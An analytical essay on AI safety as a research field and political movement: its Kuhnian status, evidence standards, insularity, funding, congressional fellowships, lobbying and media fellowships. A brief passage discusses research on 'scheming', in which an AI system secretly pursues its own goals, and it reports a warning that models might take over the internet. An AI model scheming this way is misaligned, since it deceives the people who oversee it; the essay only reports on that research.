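Some alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic". The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, who used "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for an achievement so convincing that a whole community takes it as the model for further work. Newton's mechanics, for example, gave astronomers problems to solve, methods for solving them and a way to tell whether they had succeeded. Kuhn called the work that follows such an achievement "normal science" and compared it to solving puzzles.

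Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools compete, each with its own theories and methods. Kuhn wrote that such periods have "frequent and deep debates over legitimate methods, problems, and standards of solution" (quoted in *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, 2025). Much of AI safety fits this description. Some researchers want a mathematical theory of agents before anyone builds a powerful one, while others work on interpretability or control. Researchers in one school often doubt that the other schools' work would make a superintelligent system safe even if it succeeded. Nobody has such a system to test, so no experiment can settle the dispute yet.

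Lacking a paradigm does not necessarily stop AI safety from being a scientific field. Kuhn thought that the people who studied optics before Newton were scientists, even though their combined work fell short of science. He also left open whether any of the social sciences had a paradigm, yet universities have departments for them. Parts of AI safety already look like what Kuhn called normal science. In adversarial robustness, for instance, researchers try to stop tiny changes to an image from fooling a classifier, and they largely agree on how big a change to allow and how to score a defence.

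Sceptics of the label add that Kuhn was writing about attempts to explain nature, while much of AI safety is closer to engineering. Engineers can agree that a bridge must stand up while they argue about how to build it. This argument is weaker for AI safety because Jha and colleagues show that people who use the word "alignment" often disagree about what they are building.

### Methods and standards of evidence

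Safety researchers agree more about methods. *Whose Safety?* used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers by their titles and abstracts, and found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics (scores that software can compute). Only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The study presents this as a failing, and it may be one, but nearly all safety researchers measure results in a similar way, so they at least meet the test of shared methods.

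Researchers disagree about how good these methods are. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo et al.) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Most agreed that studies with human participants would be valuable, though technical researchers tended to value them less. The researchers disagreed about which of these studies produce valid evidence. One interviewee complained that "people have this obsession with a single metric".

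In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University raises the more basic objection that the standards of machine learning are wrong for safety research. Someone who wants to show that a model can write working code needs only examples. A safety researcher has to show that a model will not do something dangerous, even if a user tries to make it, and even if the model behaves better when it is being tested. A score of 99.9% is excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1% may include a catastrophic failure. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie thinks the evidence should be stronger where the possible harm is worse, but does not propose a similar number for AI because nobody has the accident statistics to calculate one.

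Navaie finds five shortcomings in alignment research. Researchers usually measure average performance when they should look for the worst case. They often release code and data late, incompletely or not at all. Independent researchers seldom check their results. They report the uncertainty that is easy to calculate and neglect the possibility that their assumptions are wrong. They gain little by finding flaws in each other's work. To correct this, Navaie proposes a code of eight principles under which researchers would, among other things, register their plans in advance, publish failures, and commission at least one hostile replication of any major safety claim.

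The evidence for these shortcomings is still limited. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded all the papers alone, and with only ten in the sample, the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. A separate scoring of eight influential papers was meant only to show that the scoring system works. Navaie says that independent replication is also uncommon in mainstream AI. The lack of it is more serious in AI safety, where a mistaken safety claim may lead a company to release a dangerous model.

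### Where researchers publish

By the usual academic standard of peer-reviewed publication, AI safety has done well in a short time. At the ten conferences covered by *Whose Safety?*, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 (about 35) to 6.4% in 2025 (nearly 1,300). Most appeared at the main machine learning and language processing conferences, which reject most submissions.

AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They took the ethics papers from the proceedings of two specialist conferences. They found no equivalent for safety, so they added to their earlier collection by searching the output of individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, MIRI, several universities and Britain's AI Security Institute.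 The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) now runs a conference, but it is for both communities.

Much AI safety research never goes through a conference, or does so only after the people interested in it have read it. Researchers post papers online as preprints, before peer review, and companies publish technical reports about their own models. Others write on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where readers often respond quickly and in detail. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains that joining the Forum requires the trust of existing members, and that a job in alignment is not enough. The responses there are a kind of peer review, but by people who already belong to the group.

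*Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper by social work researchers, describes AI safety as a community whose research circulates largely as preprints from industry laboratories, and says that it has not yet consolidated as a discipline. Preprints are a poor reason for thinking so, since physicists have relied on them for decades. The paper also says that the name for the concern keeps changing, from algorithmic fairness to responsible AI to AI safety. But fairness and safety are different concerns, and the people who work on them mostly work separately.

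### How separate it is from AI ethics

The best measurement of this separation is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, in the proceedings of the 2026 IASEAI conference. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They then linked coauthors in a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. The network therefore shows who works with whom, but not who reads or cites whom.

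Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. The pure safety and pure ethics groups are similar in size, so random pairing would have produced around half. Chains of co-authors also linked the two communities less often than expected by chance. Within five steps, 16.9% of possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

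In Roytburg and Miller's study, the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the safety and ethics communities, which they take as a sign that the link is fragile. The figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and has little to do with safety and ethics. Just over half of the authors counted as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both lists. The study also left out preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

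Roytburg and Miller regret the divide, but a field needs some boundary, and their results are good evidence that AI safety has one. The study doesn't show whether this boundary is unusually strong, because it makes no comparison with specialists in areas such as computer vision and robotics, who may keep to themselves just as much.

### Training and entry

Newcomers to AI safety may take a doctorate, as newcomers to physics do, but many enter through short programmes outside the universities. The best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. ARENA also trains alignment researchers. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reported that it had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A place at MATS works as a credential because people in AI safety know how competitive it is, but a hiring committee in another science may never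 have heard of it.

Universities play a larger part than this suggests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and safety is now a popular subject in computer science departments. Of the researchers Bo and colleagues surveyed for *Studying People to Study AI*, about 71% worked in academia and 68% had a doctorate or were working towards one. But the survey recruited mainly through the IASEAI conference, which probably attracts more academics than a typical gathering of alignment researchers in Berkeley. Respondents had spent an average of only 4.4 years in safety or ethics research.

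Governments now employ AI safety researchers too. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes its own safety research, and Paul Christiano became head of safety at its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These posts matter for the field's autonomy because neither donors nor AI companies pay the salaries.

### Is it too insular?

Critics say that AI safety researchers spend too much time with people who agree with them. In the culture that Ahmed and colleagues described, many researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area live with, date or share offices with colleagues, funders and employees of AI companies. Transformer argues that this lets a few ideas dominate and leads people to mistake groupthink for truth. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream conferences and so keep rediscovering existing methods.

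Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of the 1970s. Scientists who raised chimpanzees and taught them signs believed the animals were using language. When Herbert Terrace reviewed the films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been copying his trainers. Summerfield and colleagues fear that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect AI to go rogue may similarly over-interpret what their models do. They take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence for it. Their paper also counts in AI safety's favour, because they work in AI safety themselves and published the criticism openly.

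Defenders of the forums and preprints reply that academia gave them little choice. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". US federal agencies had little interest in funding it, and no university could afford to train the largest models. Peer review is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. The quality of reviews is also unreliable, because some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do their reviewing.

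This explains well why AI safety developed outside the universities, but it is a weaker reason for staying outside now. The conferences have accepted more than 2,000 safety papers since 2020, and students want to study the subject. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that researchers outside academia gave for not publishing at machine learning conferences, including that they were too busy, that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and that they did not know how to write such papers. Faster reviewing would not solve the last two problems. It may still be rational for someone who expects superintelligence in two years to skip the paper and start the next experiment, but other people then have less reason to believe the result.

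### Who decides what counts as good work

Donors have a lot of influence over who does AI safety research and what they work on. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI between January 2024 and the publication of Transformer's article, and it is also Transformer's main funder. A small circle of donors with similar views pays for many of the training programmes, including MATS and ARENA. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of associated grantmakers. If he is right, this is the loss of autonomy that Bourdieu described. But research that donors favour can still lose support. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its own mechanistic interpretability work after its researchers reported that one of the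 most popular techniques did worse than simpler ones on a practical task.

Concentrated funding did not stop molecular biology from becoming a science. In the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation was one of its most important patrons. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran the foundation's natural science programme, decided that biology needed the tools of physics and chemistry. He funded people who would use them, and he named the field in 1938. Weaver had as much say over what biologists studied as any AI safety donor has today. But he could not decide whether a proposed protein structure was correct, because rival laboratories could check it against X-ray photographs. After the Second World War governments took over much of the funding.

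Relying on a few donors does not disqualify AI safety as a scientific field, provided that the donors choose only the questions and not the answers. Donor influence is a greater danger here than it was in molecular biology, because claims about future systems are harder to check than the structure of a protein, so a donor's mistaken assumption could survive longer.

Dependence on companies is a more serious problem, because companies can affect the answers too. They own the most capable models and decide which outsiders may study them, and their own researchers need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said that claims about the benefits of AI had to meet a much lower standard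 than claims about its dangers. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they describe people other than scientific peers deciding which results the field sees.

Outsiders often cannot repeat an AI company's experiments on its most capable systems, although the British and American institutes test some models before release. Medicine has long had a similar problem, because drug companies own the compounds they test and pay for many of the trials, and some have buried unfavourable results. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that their sponsors had not registered in advance, and drug regulators can demand the data. Pharmacology was a science before these reforms, but doctors had less reason to trust the companies' claims. AI safety is at a similar stage. A company's report that its own newest model is safe deserves about as much trust as a drug trial that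 only the manufacturer has seen, while research that anyone can check on openly available models deserves the trust people give to other sciences.

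## Is AI safety an elite lobby?

Part of AI safety works as an elite lobby. A few wealthy donors have paid for advisers, think tanks and reporters in and around the American government, and some of the people they pay have had close access to officials. There is much less evidence that this access has changed the law. Technology companies also spend far more on lobbying than safety groups do.

American law defines lobbying more narrowly than sociologists do. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbyist is someone whom a client pays to contact officials more than once, and who spends at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. Lobbyists must register and disclose what they earn or spend. Sociologists use the word for any organised effort to shape policy through access. A foundation that pays the salary of a senator's adviser is not lobbying in the legal sense, because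 the adviser works for the senator. But the adviser may have more influence over a bill than any registered lobbyist, since she can keep advising the senator after the lobbyists have left.

### The Politico investigation

The charge became famous in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Horizon selects and trains the fellows, then pays them while they work full time for a host office, which gets a technically trained adviser at no charge. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits do this.

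Some of the hosts were central to AI legislation. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for it. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, though Young's office said its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce Committees.

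Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows, much less than it gave to think tanks. In the spring of 2023 it gave $15.5 million to RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government, with $5.5 million for work on advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million in two grants, one before the center's launch in 2019 and another in 2021. It also gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, some months before that group published its statement on extinction.

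CSET depended almost entirely on this one donor. RAND, by contrast, gets more than half its funding from the federal government, according to Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile account from the right. But RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend the donor's two grants as he saw fit, and Politico called him a luminary of effective altruism. RAND said its rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions.

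The investigation's best evidence of an attempt to change a particular law concerned RAND, not Horizon. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people at another donor's policy network. He said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan was not yet final. This was lobbying in the sociological sense, whether or not the law required anyone to register it.

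### Conflicts of interest

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker, not an AI company, so that description depends on the donors' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more worried about concealment. He asked readers to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, using a nominally separate foundation to supply congressional offices with foreign policy experts.

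Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursues no particular policy goals, does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and does not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

A 2022 document complicates this reply. That August, Open Philanthropy updated a description of the fellowship, which invited applications from people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. The description also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, Horizon's own page about the fellowship no longer included the wording about shared interests.

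The document suggests that the donor's priorities influenced whom the programme hoped to attract. But people can be interested in catastrophic risks without believing they are likely, so seeking applicants with that interest does not amount to testing their opinions. People who already worry about catastrophe are also more likely to apply for such a fellowship, so Horizon could end up with many of them without screening anybody.

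Zwetsloot's reply is a good answer to the suspicion that Horizon sends believers to Congress with instructions, but it does not answer Stretton, whose rule would keep fellows from working on their funder's subject whatever they believed.

### Other privately funded fellowships

Stretton's rule would also affect programmes that few people object to. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both pointed to TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, and to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has run a fellowship for scientists since 1973. Scientific societies pay for many AAAS fellows in Congress. The American Chemical Society, for example, sponsors fellows and also has opinions about research budgets and chemical regulation.

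The difference is that the AAAS has many sponsors with unrelated interests, while Horizon began with one donor who had a well-known view of the subject its fellows would work on. The programmes are also less separate than they were. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile of Horizon's grantmaking, lists grants of $240,000 to TechCongress, $150,000 to the AAAS and $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists.

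Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped to write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, made a less flattering comparison when he told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt. Schmidt, the former head of Google, had helped to fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration, partly through the Federation of American Scientists. This is the closer parallel, since Schmidt was also a single rich donor with strong views on AI. But he mainly wanted America to build and adopt AI faster than China, so donors can use the same method to promote goals other than safety.

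All these programmes exist because the government employs few people who understand the technology. Zwetsloot said he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. They were still needed in October 2026, when Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Republican, was about to become the first to do so.

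### Fellows and think tanks since 2023

Horizon has grown a good deal since the investigation. By late 2025 it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Others had gone to the White House and to think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation. In July 2026 Horizon said it had more than 100 fellows and alumni in an advertisement on Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows earn $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. Placements last one to two years, according to a notice at Rutgers. Many fellows stay in government afterwards.

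Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it has many donors across the political spectrum. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that Horizon received about $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. Another $17.4 million, or 58%, came through three institutions that manage donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose holders can stay anonymous. Horizon may well have many donors, but the filings do not show how many people gave through those accounts.

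*The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described three think tanks that appeared at about the same time as Horizon's first fellows. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received money from Open Philanthropy through another non-profit. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance, and said within about two months that it had met two dozen lawmakers. The entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation himself.

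Organisations other than Horizon now supply fellows too. *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) describes a fellowship that GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, ran in Washington that summer. In October, the Federation of American Scientists introduced a group of fellows in *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026). They will work on subjects such as how the government should test advanced models before using them.

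The critics have changed too. In 2023 they were mostly AI ethics researchers, who feared that Congress would regulate the wrong things, but by September 2026 the loudest were on the right and feared it would regulate too much. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, repeated the accusation that groups warning about AI are not independent. The Foundation for Freedom Online compared safety evaluators to the researchers who advised social media companies on disinformation. It also criticised the head of the evaluation group METR for having once favoured open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR influences policy.

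### Registered lobbying

AI safety groups also lobby in the legal sense, though most started only recently. American charities may do only limited lobbying, so several groups have set up sister organisations with a tax status that allows unlimited lobbying. The Center for AI Safety registered its first federal lobbyist in 2023. Its sister organisation spent about $420,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, although the wiki's automated check could not confirm the figure. The wiki's page on *Americans for Responsible Innovation* puts that group's lobbying spending at $2.1 million but does not specify the period.

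Americans for Responsible Innovation has hired people who know Congress well. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. The group's agenda covers more than catastrophic risks. According to Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying, the group has lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent, and on government spending related to AI.

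Safety groups may get more for their money in the states, where fewer lobbyists compete for attention. Encode and an organisation called SAIP spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Days after they registered to lobby, a Republican lawmaker introduced a bill they supported, which would require safety plans from companies that run chatbots. The timing suggests that they had talked to him beforehand, but it doesn't show whether they persuaded him or he already agreed with them.

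These are small sums by Washington's standards. Anthropic alone spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In response to the Politico investigation, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) pointed out that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million in 2022. Much of that spending was on tax, antitrust and other matters unrelated to AI, but by February 2026 one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026).

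The gap is even wider in elections. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. Not all of this money went to opposing regulation. The total includes $20 million from Anthropic to Public First, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that opposes AI regulation, attributed $5.9 billion in past spending to a network of donors around Coefficient Giving. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that the project shares an address and financial connections with an institute run by Trump's former chief of staff. Coefficient Giving's known grants to AI safety total more than half a billion dollars, so the $5.9 billion probably includes a great deal of spending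 on other things.

### Reporters and their funders

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters in newsrooms, much as Horizon places fellows in government offices. It pays them for nine months, with stipends from $60,000 to $110,000 depending on place and experience, according to its announcement, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (2025). The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Tarbell's largest donor is Coefficient Giving, and the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have each given between $100,000 and $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

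In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that one of those non-profits, the Future of Life Institute, helped to fund the reporter's fellowship, and NBC added a disclosure to the article. Tani (2025) reported the dispute for Semafor in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. Semafor had also taken on a Tarbell fellow that year, and ended the arrangement after a few weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

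Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors has any control over what fellows write, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. Reporters hired to cover AI would be expected to write about these subjects, and the newspaper did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. The fellows also wrote about deepfakes, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centres, which are closer to the concerns of AI ethics. The NBC case was still a conflict of interest, and readers should have known about the funding from the start, even if the article was entirely accurate.

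The same donors fund some of the best-known writing on AI safety. Transformer is a Tarbell project, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. Frazier was a Tarbell fellow when he compared the AI safety community to play-doh. 80,000 Hours and the company that runs LessWrong have both received large grants from Open Philanthropy.

The AI industry also pays for journalism. Axios's *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) discloses that OpenAI funded the expansion of Axios's local newsletters to several cities. OpenAI and Microsoft also pay for two-year AI fellows at metropolitan newspapers (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). These fellows help newspapers make money with AI and do not report on it, so they are less of a problem than a sponsored reporter. But a newspaper that relies on OpenAI's money has a reason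 to be careful about offending the company.

### From presence to influence

Having a fellow in a senator's office doesn't prove influence. To show influence, a critic would have to find a bill that changed, a subject that rose or fell on the agenda, or a vote that went differently because of AI safety's money and people. This is difficult partly because offices already interested in AI are the most likely to want a fellow who knows about it. Heinrich, for example, co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Horizon existed.

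Free staff can affect legislation even if they change nobody's mind. In 2006 the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbying is mostly a "legislative subsidy", in which lobbyists supply information and labour to legislators who already agree with them. A Horizon fellowship closely fits this description. If Hall and Deardorff are right, a fellow would not convert a sceptical senator, but might enable a sympathetic one to write a bill he would otherwise not have had time for.

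The GAIN AI Act is the most suggestive case involving a bill. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced it in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best AI chips. Many people in AI safety favour such controls, and Horizon's published profiles of two other fellows mention work on them. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether his fellow had helped with the bill. Senators added the bill to their version of the annual defence act, but Congress left it out of the final version after Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lobbied against it. Many Republicans who have never worried about rogue AI also want to keep advanced chips from China, so Banks may have introduced the bill without his fellow's influence.

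Licensing is a clearer failure. Matheny and Alstott advocated it, Blumenthal proposed it, and Congress did not pass it. Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described the industry's response. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House's AI task force, called licences for advanced models "the wrong path". His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, said being scared was not enough and he would need to know what specific threat a law was meant to stop.

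AI safety probably had more success with the executive branch. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action the White House was about to take. Biden signed his executive order on AI at the end of that month. This is better evidence than a list of fellows, because it connects an organisation to a decision. But "informed" could mean anything from drafting a clause to supplying a footnote, and Matheny had reason to encourage the staff he was addressing.

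Influence on the agenda is the hardest kind to measure. In 2023 Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", and the next year he and three colleagues proposed a framework for preventing catastrophic uses of AI. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Ten years earlier, few members of Congress would have talked about AI this way. Donors helped make that language respectable, but by 2026 legislators had also seen a series of AI-assisted cyberattacks and heard warnings from the heads of the leading companies.

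*Whose Safety?* makes the stronger claim that AI safety shifted governments' attention away from present harms "through political and monetary influence". The paper's data cannot test this, because they measure what researchers published, not what officials did. Still, the worry is reasonable. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress tends to get one chance to act on a technology before it moves on, so time spent on extinction might leave less time for discrimination. In the following three years, Congress passed neither a licensing law nor a general law against algorithmic discrimination, which suggests that AI safety did not simply replace AI ethics.

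The evidence that lobbying changed votes is the weakest. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise a letter in which 260 state lawmakers, split almost evenly between the parties, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. The Senate then rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Lobbying probably did not decide that result, since the ban would have failed even if a third of the senators who opposed it had changed sides.

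### A shared ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think critics who focus on funding miss the main source of power. They argue that a set of related beliefs unites the people who build advanced AI, the people who warn about it and the people who fund both. They call these beliefs the TESCREAL bundle, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and Extropians were an early, optimistic group of them. Singularitarians expect a superintelligence to transform the world, and cosmists hope intelligence will spread through space. "Rationalism" here refers to the community around LessWrong.

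*Whose Safety?* summarises the argument that these movements inherited ideas about intelligence and IQ from the eugenicists of the early twentieth century, and that they share a story in which superintelligence brings either utopia or extinction. Because both endings make superintelligence the most important subject in the world, fear of it can lead people to try to build it before somebody less careful does. The harms that AI does to particular groups, such as black people, then seem minor because they do not threaten humanity as a whole.

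Matheny didn't need instructions from Moskovitz, and RAND can truthfully say that no donor influences its findings, if the donor chose to fund people who already agreed with him. The think tanks of 2023 got their money from different places, but they also had links to effective altruism. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard, and the founder of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had once helped to run a project to start such groups at every college. Matsakis placed these organisations in the same broad ideological tradition, despite their disagreements over details.

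Defenders reply that the origins of an idea do not settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who founded much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and AI ethics researchers use Pearson's and Fisher's methods to detect racial discrimination. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, have accused Torres of treating loose connections between very different people as something like a conspiracy. The members of the supposed bundle also disagree about policy. In 2026 some of them spent millions of dollars to elect candidates whom others were spending millions to defeat, and a theory that puts them all on one side cannot explain that disagreement.

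The theory also fits AI safety less well as more people join. Hinton and Bengio came to their fears through decades of research on neural networks, and the bishops and union leaders of the Pro-Human Assembly are not transhumanists. Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about the donors and the older institutes. Effective altruists are not a cross-section of the public. In a 2024 survey cited by Nolan and Forlini, about 69% of them were men, 75% were white, and their average age was 32. They may be an educational elite, but few are rich, and a shared background does not prove that they control policy together.

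### The conservative legal movement

The American conservative legal movement is another donor-backed network that gained lasting influence. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles studied how conservatives challenged liberal dominance of the law. Their first attempt, in the 1970s, mostly failed. Businesses paid for conservative law firms that were supposed to argue for the public interest, but the firms stayed too close to their sponsors and often defended particular companies instead.

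Later donors were more patient. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes in law and economics at leading universities, where the ideas had to survive criticism from other scholars. Foundations also supported the Federalist Society, which conservative and libertarian students founded in 1982. It held debates, invited liberals to take part, and took no official positions on law or policy. In Teles's account, this restraint made the society more influential because it earned respect and held together people who disagreed, while its members pursued their aims through other organisations and in government. Horizon's statement that it takes no policy positions may therefore be true and still be poor evidence of how much influence it has.

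The conservative lawyers had advantages that AI safety lacks. The Federalist Society attracted tens of thousands of members, so it was always more than a few donors and their employees. Republican presidents wanted judges with its outlook, and federal judges serve for life, while a Horizon fellowship lasts a year or two. AI safety has no party of its own, and Nolan and Forlini reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon was posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The conservatives also had longer to succeed, with more than 20 years between the society's founding and its clearest victories on the Supreme Court. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for only about eight years when Politico investigated it.

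Researchers have measured some of the conservatives' influence. From 1976 the legal scholar Henry Manne ran short economics courses for federal judges, funded by companies and foundations, and by 1990 about 40% of the judges had attended. The economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu compared judges' decisions before and after the course, and found that those who attended became more conservative in economic cases and ruled against regulators more often. Nobody has yet published a similar study of Horizon. Such a study would compare the bills and hearings of offices before and after a fellow arrived with those of offices that wanted a fellow but didn't get one.

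## Does AI safety serve the AI companies?

Some warnings about AI help the leading AI companies, and some of the rules that people in AI safety have proposed would help them too. But there is little evidence that the companies invented the warnings for this purpose. In 2026 some of the industry's richest people spent heavily against politicians who took the warnings seriously.

The suspicion that AI safety serves the AI companies spread in September 2026. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He warned that models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, endorsed the call. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, the journalist Judd Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless"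 and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

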